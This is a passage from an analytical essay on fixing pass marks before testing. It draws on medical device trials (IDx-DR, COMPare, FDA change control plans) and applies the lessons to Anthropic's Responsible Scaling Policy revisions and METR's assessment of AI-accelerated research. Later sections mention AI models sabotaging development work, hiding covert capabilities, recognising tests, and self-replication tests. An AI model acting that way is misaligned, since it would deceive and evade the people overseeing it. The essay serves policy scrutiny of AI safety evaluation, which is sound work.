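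Sensitivity also depends on how missing results are treated. Seventy-three patients completed the procedures but had no usable result. For 40 of them, the reading centre had no completed grading. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results assuming IDx-DR was wrong about all 40, and sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval starting at 76.7%, still above 75%. The other 33 had photographs that IDx-DR rejected as too poor to analyse, and ten of those patients had the disease. If those ten counted as missed cases, the observed sensitivity would drop from 87.4% to 83.2%. One reason not to count them as missed is that the instructions tell clinics to retest or refer anyone who gets no result.

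The FDA considered more than whether the system met the endpoints. In its summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, it calls 85% and 82.5% "performance thresholds" and then weighs benefits against risks. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a case the system missed, and a false alarm leads only to an eye examination the patient should have every year anyway. The gate was therefore advisory, but an outside agency made the decision.

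### The argument about moving goalposts

The argument that a rule fixed in advance resists goalpost-moving depends on four premises:

1. Whoever reports or acts on the result has a stake in it.
2. They could choose between analyses after seeing the data.
3. A dated record of the plan exposes later changes.
4. Somebody compares that record with the report.

If all four hold, people will notice a moved goalpost. For the rule to deter anyone, getting noticed must also cost them something.

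IDx had a stake in the trial, since it paid for it and its president, Michael Abràmoff, was the first author. According to Healio's *Artificial intelligence zeroes in on DR* (2018), the organisers raised $22 million to complete the study.

Besides the main sensitivity figure of 87.2%, the paper also gives 85.9% if the thickness scans count towards the diagnosis and 97.4% for disease that threatens sight. Each figure is a reasonable measure, but a company that could choose its main outcome after seeing the results would be tempted to advertise 97.4%. Measuring more outcomes also makes a good result by luck more likely. If a drug does nothing and a trial measures twelve independent outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant benefit is about 26% under the usual test.

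According to a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah, IDx submitted the trial to the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov on 10 November 2016, and the first patient enrolled in January 2017. The entry lists five primary outcomes but no pass marks, so checking the 85% requires the protocol and statistical plan, which Abràmoff and colleagues published with the paper. Another copy of the entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Multi-center Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device*, records that the company amended the protocol in 2023, years after the main results, to add an analysis of macular swelling in the same patients.

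Dates can also show that a plan was registered late. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 trial of a successor to IDx-DR as "preregistered", but it gives 3 March as the start of enrolment and 29 March as the date of registration. The 26-day gap may not have affected the results, but the plan was not on the public record when the trial started.

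The FDA could compare the record with the report, since it had commented on the trial's design and later reviewed the results. Such checking is tedious and can miss small inconsistencies. The agency's summary says in one place that, of the 73 missing patients, 40 had no grading and 33 had no output from IDx-DR, but elsewhere it gives these numbers as 35 and 38.

### Did registration change the results of heart trials?

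Some evidence from heart research suggests that trials find a benefit less often when researchers have to commit themselves in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before their results were published.

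The best evidence that registration caused the drop is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to switch their main outcome to one of those measures, the success rate might have stayed close to its earlier level.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other causes. Later trials might have compared new treatments with effective drugs instead of placebos, which would make a benefit harder to show, but the share using placebos barely changed (60% before, 64% after). Industry funding should have pushed results the other way, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support. A shortage of promising drugs is a poor explanation because researchers had already studied nearly all the treatments. Kaplan and Irvin found it harder to rule out improvements in ordinary heart care, which leave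 a new treatment less room to help. The institute also became more involved in running trials, taking a direct part in nearly 80% of the later ones, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

A change in the type of outcome doesn't account for the drop either. Many early trials measured blood pressure, weight or artery width, which a drug can improve without preventing heart attacks, while most later trials counted deaths or events such as strokes. But among trials whose main outcome was death or a cardiovascular event, the study's tables show a benefit in 7 of 14 before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

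The timing is a bigger problem for the case for registration. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry. Some of them had probably been running for years when they registered. For those trials, the entry could stop researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it could not show that they had chosen the outcome before collecting any data. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot establish a cause. Registration probably accounts for part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but these 55 trials cannot show how large a part.

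### Switched outcomes and slow corrections

Registration only helps if somebody checks trial reports against the register. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing each report with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. Fifty-eight reports (87%) had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter under the reporting guidelines that all five journals were listed as endorsing.

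That percentage includes trials that left out or added only minor outcomes. The reports correctly presented 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary outcomes, and 13 trials left out at least one main outcome altogether. On average, each report added more than five outcomes that were not in the plan, without saying so. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes altered any trial's conclusion. They cite an earlier review that included eight studies of how switching outcomes affected statistical significance, and in half of the trials switching favoured significant results.

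The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all of theirs online immediately, while *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20 after an average of 150 days. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took the researchers between one and seven hours per trial.

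The editors at *Annals* also objected that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", because researchers cannot design a trial perfectly at the outset and sometimes choose a poor measure. That is true, and the guidelines let researchers change an outcome after the trial has begun if they disclose the change and give their reasons. Goldacre and colleagues followed this rule when they added two outcomes to their own study and declared them. The reports of the 67 trials declared only 14% of their new outcomes.

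The third premise held in these trials, since the dated records exposed the changes. The fourth held only because a team of volunteers and academics did work that the journals had left undone, and the researchers and editors who were caught usually faced no consequences. The team also found three different sets of planned outcomes for a single trial, spread over two registries and a protocol. An AI company would create the same difficulty if it published one version of a gate in its policy and another in a model's test report. One authoritative version would help, as would a checker who can delay the release.

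### Updating a device without moving the pass mark

A trial tests one version of a system, but AI developers want to keep improving theirs. When IDx-DR was authorised, the company gave the FDA a protocol describing how large a change to the software would require a new submission. A later version, 2.3, required one. The device record *K213037 IDx-DR v2.3* shows that the FDA took 269 days to clear it, in June 2022. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the evidence came from data collected in the original trial, on which the new version had a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%.

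A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid that wait. When the maker first applies for authorisation, it describes the updates it intends to make and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those updates without applying again. The agency proposed the idea for AI devices in 2019, and Congress later gave it a legal basis in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That section covers medical devices of every type, according to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* (2024).

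The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain three things:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
- an assessment of their impact, which the FDA's 2024 version of the guidance explains as their benefits and risks and the measures to reduce those risks.

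The guidance is not binding, but an approved plan becomes part of the device's authorised description, and the maker has to follow it exactly. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the maker needs a new submission if a change is not in the plan or cannot meet the plan's acceptance criteria. If a change fails its test, the regulator therefore decides what happens next, and the maker cannot lower the pass mark itself.

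*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes one such update to Fibresolve, tested by the maker's own researchers. Fibresolve analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The first version used only the scan, and the second adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan required the new version to meet the original pass marks, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The study also had to show that neither measure was 10 or more percentage points lower than the old version's.

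Both versions analysed the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. These differences could be due to chance, but the update only had to avoid a large loss. The lower ends of the new version's confidence intervals were 34.4% for sensitivity and 83.0% for specificity, both above their pass marks. In the IDx-DR trial, by contrast, the interval extended below the 85% pass mark. Fixed pass marks also keep small losses from adding up over successive versions. An update could lose nine points of sensitivity and still pass the comparison with the previous version, but a series of such updates would soon bring sensitivity below the 30% pass mark.

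Retesting on the same 300 patients makes the comparison precise, because both versions face the same easy and difficult cases. It also brings back the problem of an overused test set. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues trained the new version on other patients, so it could not memorise the answers. But they already knew how the first version had performed on these 300, and each further update tested on them would weaken the evidence a little more.

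*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found these plans documented in only a minority of the devices authorised in 2024. The FDA didn't issue its final guidance until December of that year. The finding doesn't show whether the plans led to safer updates.

The most useful feature for AI developers is that the pass marks stay fixed while the product changes. Anthropic has done nearly the opposite, amending its policy as its models became more capable. A company could copy the arrangement by listing the kinds of update it expects to make to a released model, such as new tools or further training, and naming the tests each must pass. Any other update would have to go through the full gate again.

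### What medicine has that tests of dangerous capabilities lack

The IDx-DR trial had a defined population. The FDA authorised the system for adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and ten ordinary clinics could find 900 such people. Tests for misuse of a language model lack this advantage, because nobody can recruit a representative sample of the people who will attempt it.

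The trial could check the system's answers against whether each patient had the disease on the day of the visit, which readers who had not seen those answers could usually establish. From photographs, the readers recognised swelling at the centre of the retina in only 6 of the 19 patients whose thickness scans showed it, but because researchers had both kinds of image, they could measure how much the photographs missed. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons can't be checked this way, because nobody can let the harm happen to find out whether the test was right. A developer can report a model's score on such a test but can't measure the test's sensitivity, meaning the share of truly dangerous models it would catch.

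Medicine also has a regulator that does not profit from the product. The FDA advised on the endpoints, examined the results and could have refused authorisation. At most AI companies, according to the published frameworks, the executives who want to release a model also make the final decision on whether it passed. An outside regulator could make that decision instead, but it would still lack a defined population and an observed outcome.

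The incentives differ too. IDx had to prove that its system could detect disease, and poor photographs or badly trained staff would have lowered the measured sensitivity, so the company had good reason to run the trial carefully. A developer facing a capability gate has the opposite incentive, because careless testing can make its model look less capable and so help it pass.

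## Anthropic: tests named in advance, then replaced by a written argument

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes. It has revised that framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, eight times since September 2023. In the first version, it committed to named tests and a margin of safety. Under the current version, 3.4, it publishes written arguments about risk and chooses the evidence as it goes. Anthropic keeps the old versions online with a changelog, so outsiders can examine whether experience justified each change or the company was making a rule easier to meet.

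### Version 1.0: named tests and a sixfold margin

The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft of the weights. If a model reached a specified level of capability, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards in place or pause, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original promise as one "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

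One set of tests covered autonomy, meaning a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, obtain resources and keep itself running. Each task would take an expert two to eight hours, and Anthropic treated the first list of tasks as a placeholder. Under the pass mark in its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, a model crossed the threshold if it completed at least half of the tasks, each in at least 10% of attempts. This mark was cautious because, with ten attempts per task, one success was enough, so a model with a true success rate of 7% had about an even chance of getting credit for the task.

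Anthropic measured the safety margin in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the efficiency of algorithms. It was to design its tests to give warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected a model to become dangerous. It was to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. A model that had just cleared the tests could therefore grow fourfold before the next round and still be at only two-thirds of that expected danger level.

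After a year, the company reviewed how well it had kept to these rules. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls from that review:

- it completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline;
- it replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy, which arguably required an amendment;
- some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers;
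- the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin, because nobody knew how to predict it with confidence.

Anthropic judged that none of these problems put the safety of its models at much risk, which is plausible for a three-day delay. The missing margin is more serious, since the whole test schedule depended on it. Anthropic responded to the elicitation gap by tracking such gaps more closely, and to the other three problems by loosening or rewording the rules. Still, outsiders can discuss the three-day delay only because Anthropic had committed to a deadline.

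### Version 2.0 and the brittleness argument

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed the requirement for pre-specified evaluations. Anthropic instead had to make an affirmative case that a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from each capability threshold. It could then deploy the model under ASL-2. It could also deploy a model under ASL-3 once the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. The new version dropped the sixfold margin and the rule that testers use 1% of compute on elicitation. Instead, testers had to match the effort expected of real attackers and informally estimate how capable later models would be. Anthropic also extended the time limit between assessments from three months to six, because the shorter limit had pushed teams to run tests often when they could have been improving them.

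The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives three reasons for abandoning fixed tests. Such tests can miss new risks. They can also be too strict, because a model may reach the pass mark while still well short of real danger. Finally, the company's most accurate tests changed so often that asking the Board to approve them in advance was impractical.

This brittleness argument is correct about tests. A score is evidence of danger only under assumptions about how the task relates to the harm and how well the testers elicited the model's ability, and both can change within months. For example, Anthropic originally required stronger safeguards for any model that reached the autonomy threshold, but decided within a year that abilities at that level didn't need them. Version 2.0 turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads only to further testing.

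But the argument only supports changing tests often. A company can replace its test for every model and still record the new test and its pass mark before running it. A safety officer could do this in an afternoon, without Board approval. Medical device makers do something similar when they agree with the FDA in advance on how they will test each kind of update. Anthropic's reasons for not keeping its 2023 tests don't explain why it should see the results before deciding what would count as a bad one.

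One advantage of the affirmative case over a simple capability gate was that it put the burden of proof on the company. An inconclusive result should therefore have counted against release under the weaker safeguards. Whether it did depended on how Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the manager in charge of the policy, interpreted "sufficiently".

### Two changes in the spring of 2025

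Anthropic made two further amendments shortly before it first had to apply ASL-3. In version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it had a model at the level below, so it no longer had to have ASL-4 evaluations ready by the time it had an ASL-3 model. The company said that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised to reconsider all of its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

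On 14 May, version 2.2 narrowed the security standard for ASL-3. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On 22 May, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the release of Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic argued that the threat behind its biological weapons threshold required large numbers of people to have access to an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any request, more likely than theft to give them that access, and said few employees could steal the weights anyway. The comparison is reasonable, but a single theft could also give many people access if the thief published the weights. Anthropic also argued that the risk from automated AI research came mainly from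 models acting inside the company, which protection against theft would not prevent. It could have made all these arguments before May 2025. Its policy page called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote".

### Version 3.0: the end of the unilateral pause

The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, went much further. Anthropic had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally. It must still delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong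 evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it must delay until its own measures at least match theirs.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The first was that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. The second was that one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, since the research organisation RAND describes the strongest of its security standards for model weights as "currently not possible". The third was a measurement problem, which Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity".

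In biology, for example, Anthropic's models pass most of the tests its staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, because answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than making one. To find out more, Anthropic supported a large trial in which people carried out laboratory work. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

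Any gate based on quick tests will eventually reach this state, because passing an easy test doesn't show how far above the test's level a model is. A gate can still give a clear outcome if it treats inconclusive results as failures, as the ease.ml/ci server does in `fp-free` mode. Anthropic did much the same by applying the stronger safeguards when it could not rule out danger. The company says, however, that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for persuading governments and competitors to act.

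Anthropic ended the pause commitment mainly because of the cost of the next safeguards and the behaviour of competitors. The zone of ambiguity doesn't explain the decision by itself. A company can apply affordable safeguards while it is still uncertain whether a model needs them, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. Uncertainty becomes hard to manage when the next safeguards are so expensive that the company would have to stop work until it had them.

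Anthropic added two new documents in exchange. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, and Risk Reports, published every three to six months, assess the danger from its models as a whole. The goals aren't binding, but some are quite specific. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic set the comparison and the deadline in February, and declared the goal complete on 6 October after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic judged its own result, but readers can compare it with the original goal.

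### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has revised the wording of one threshold more than any other. It concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which matters because faster research could bring every other danger forward. The main versions were:

| Version | When Anthropic considers the threshold met |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: AI fully automates entry-level research, or dramatically accelerates effective scaling |
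| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or progress is double what it would be without AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest extended pace observed without significant help from AI |

Readers had pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could mean either that AI systems improve twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done. In the April revision, Anthropic chose faster improvement in AI systems. In its example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, a year would bring two such gains, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

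If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Ajeya Cotra of METR similarly estimates, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Because good ideas also become harder to find, Cotra puts the necessary increase at perhaps tenfold. A threshold of doubled productivity would therefore have come much earlier.

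The clarification nevertheless fits the February text, which referred to progress in AI. But the April revision also replaced the fixed period 2018–2024 with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Nobody can observe that rate, so the company has to estimate it.

In July, Anthropic revised the wording to address another case, in which progress without AI would have slowed to half its former pace but AI restores it to the old level. Progress is then twice what it would otherwise be, so it could meet the April threshold without being any faster than before. Anthropic wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which each gain speeds up the next, and argued that progress in this case might just continue at a steady rate. The new wording therefore adds a comparison with the fastest pace observed over at least three model generations.

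That is a coherent reason, but the change made the threshold harder to meet. A smaller change of wording did too. The April text required only that a continuing trend "could lead to" even greater acceleration, while the July text requires that this "seems likely". Both versions also require it to be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling.

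If the threshold is met, Anthropic's plan calls for ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and records of all critical development work. AI systems would search these records for signs of sabotage. The company must also publish Risk Reports on these measures and obtain an outside review whenever it has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. It must stop training or releasing models only if one of the two situations involving competitors applies. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic requires its Board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern the company, to approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that competitors create anyway.

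### METR's assessment in November 2026

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on this threshold more than once. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR thought the small sample, coarse questions and framing made the answers weak evidence. METR also criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it.

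In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

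METR then published a broader study, based on much more access than outside evaluators usually get. A small team, equivalent to two to three full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until 29 October, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

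Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, so the pace on messier work could differ.

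The threshold is a factor of two and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic couldn't show that it was below the threshold, and critics couldn't show that it was above. A cautious gate would require Anthropic to prove that it was below, and Anthropic would fail, but the policy doesn't say who has to prove what. Anthropic found the same ambiguity in biology, but in this case a rule about confidence bounds could have resolved it before anybody collected the data.

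Cotra, who had no part in the study and saw only the public version, concludes that the threshold has already been crossed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, agrees in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the pace of progress has roughly doubled. This did not surprise him, though he was surprised that it surprised others. He also points out that the evidence depends on unreleased models. A reader with only the public models could see one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, so anyone checking this threshold from outside would probably have missed the change.

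Readers also can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. METR was free to share its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on hidden evidence. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but thinks Congress should see the full report.

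### A threshold met by expectation

In the document it filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened to it before, and by then it was also saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current models.

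The policy allows this, because it applies if Anthropic should "observe or expect" a doubling. Including expectations makes sense because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is finished, and a safeguard introduced then comes late. The wording also lets the company declare a threshold met while saying that no existing model meets it. On 9 November, one day before the filing, Anthropic had published an assessment saying it didn't consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

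A forecast, though, is even harder for outsiders to audit than a measurement. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and that its forecasts were among the material removed from METR's study. Here Anthropic used its discretion to declare the threshold met sooner, which is the cautious choice, but it could use the same discretion to wait.

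Three weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Since April, the company's policy had stated explicitly that it was free to pause when no rule required it. A voluntary pause can be as effective as a required one while it lasts, but the company can end it whenever it likes because no published rule sets the conditions. A pause in general release also doesn't prevent a company from using its new models for its own research, which is where the danger of automated research arises.

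Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December and still lists version 3.4 as current. More changes are likely. In October, the company gave itself until 15 January 2027 to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Telling an amendment from a moved goalpost

A company that never changed its policy would still be using the placeholder tasks of 2023, so the number of amendments proves little. Four things help to distinguish a justified amendment from goalpost-moving:

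- timing: the company makes the change before it knows, or can easily guess, how the old rule would apply to its next model;
- direction: the change doesn't make it easier to go ahead, or the company gives up something comparable in return;
- reasons: they would have been just as good if the results had pointed the other way, and they support this change and not merely a smaller one;
- openness: the company publishes the old text, the new text and its reasons together.

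Anthropic does well on openness. Its changelog lists every amendment, usually with a reason, and the company also publishes marked-up copies for most of them. Its record on the other points is mixed.

| Change | Effect on Anthropic's obligations | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0: affirmative case replaces fixed tests | Looser, but puts the burden of proof on the company | Justified for the tests, not for dropping pass marks |
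| 2.1: no need to define the next level's tests early | Looser, weeks before the commitment would have applied | Closer to goalpost-moving |
| 2.2: ASL-3 excludes more insiders | Looser, eight days before activation | Closest to goalpost-moving |
| 3.0: no unilateral pause | Much looser, in exchange for more reporting | Open, but an exception might have been enough |
| 3.1: meaning of doubled progress | Settles an ambiguity | Justified, apart from the unobservable baseline |
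| 3.3: threshold for new biological weapons | Looser on capability, stricter on harm | Mixed |
| 3.4: second comparison for research | Looser, as the threshold is harder to meet | Good reason, poor timing |

Version 3.3, in May 2026, made this threshold harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. Anthropic had originally set it at significantly helping expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the new text, the model must be able to replace scarce world-leading specialists, but the weapons need only be able to do as much damage as COVID-19.

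Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, a week before the date Anthropic's August report applied to. By then the company must have had much data on its own acceleration, and METR later found that one figure in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's example of a steady trend shows that the old wording was flawed. But the company hasn't published a dated list of the results its staff had seen when they rewrote the threshold, though such a list would take little effort to keep. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that those results influenced the wording.

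The dispute over version 3.0 is about whether a company should keep a promise that might put it at too great a disadvantage. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity, adds that the policy never bound the company as tightly as people assumed. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

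That defence can also be used against the change. If the old policy already allowed for reckless competitors, Anthropic could have kept the pause and invoked the exception when it needed to. METR's 2023 proposal had such an exception. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised changes of this kind, and Mowshowitz sees commercial motives at work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company won't slow down on its own and that its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. A company in that position has a strong interest in where the threshold for automated research is set.

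GovAI narrowly sides with Anthropic. Its researchers think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. They value the new reports' transparency, though the reports still rely mostly on what the company says about itself. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

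This view depends on Anthropic being unlikely to have kept the old promise. The November pause is weak evidence that it would have kept it. The pause shows that the company would hold back models without being required to and without waiting for an industry-wide agreement, but a pause it can end at will is much easier to accept than one that lasts until it reaches a fixed standard of safety. Still, the pause makes the argument that no single developer can realistically stop look less general than it did in February. The next section covers OpenAI's similar choice over a crossed threshold with its Astra model.

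### Safety cases: a test result as one piece of evidence

Anthropic's written arguments resemble a safety case, a method engineers use in fields such as nuclear power. The developer states a claim, such as "this model does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks", and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence a reviewer can examine. A test result is one piece of that evidence, and reviewers judge whether the whole argument holds.

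Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a template for this in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). It covers an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing even without safeguards. The template has four main steps:

1. List the risk models, each of which describes who might attack, what they would attack and how the AI model would help.
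2. For each one, choose proxy tasks that a model would have to manage if it could provide that help.
3. Set the conditions of the test, including the tools and effort used to draw out the model's ability.
4. Show that the model fails the tasks under those conditions, and argue back up from the results to the main claim.

The invented gate for network attacks depends on the same four steps, but its formula includes only the result of the last one. In a safety case, the developer also has to defend using a 32-step attack as the proxy task, and a reviewer can reject that choice even if the model fails every attempt. A safety case also shows how small doubts add up. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the four steps, and the doubts are independent, their confidence in the whole argument is 0.95^4, or about 81%. A gate built on the same steps is no more reliable, but a "pass" doesn't show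 the remaining 19% doubt.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is a full-length example of such an argument. Its section on misaligned models contains eight main claims, several of them divided further. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, which Anthropic supports with its experience of earlier models, its work with deliberately adversarial training and its assessment of the current models. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than it believes. The report includes a review of the argument written by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

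No program can check an argument like this, so its value depends on the reviewers. In May, METR found that Anthropic had given a survey much more weight than it deserved. In the autumn, METR could see that "less than 2" meant 1.97, but only because it had the private report. A safety case also gives a developer more freedom than a gate does. After a bad result, the developer can add a claim explaining why the result doesn't matter. The explanation may be sound, but reviewers who see only the finished case can't tell whether the developer would have accepted it before the test.

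A developer could combine the two methods by writing down, before testing, which results would defeat each claim, and then publishing the list with the finished case. If the developer planned to argue that a model was unable to carry out cyberattacks, the list might include any completed run on the 32-step network. After such a run, the developer could still argue that the model was safe, but it would have to drop the claim of inability and rely on safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview has completed the whole attack on that network, so the company can no longer make this inability argument for its strongest models.

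## OpenAI: indicative thresholds and the release of Astra

OpenAI still uses tests with numerical marks, whereas Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with written arguments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), a committee weighs the scores as evidence, and no score decides a release by itself. In August 2026 the company had to apply this procedure for the first time to a model, GPT-6 Astra, that might have reached the highest level of danger OpenAI recognises.

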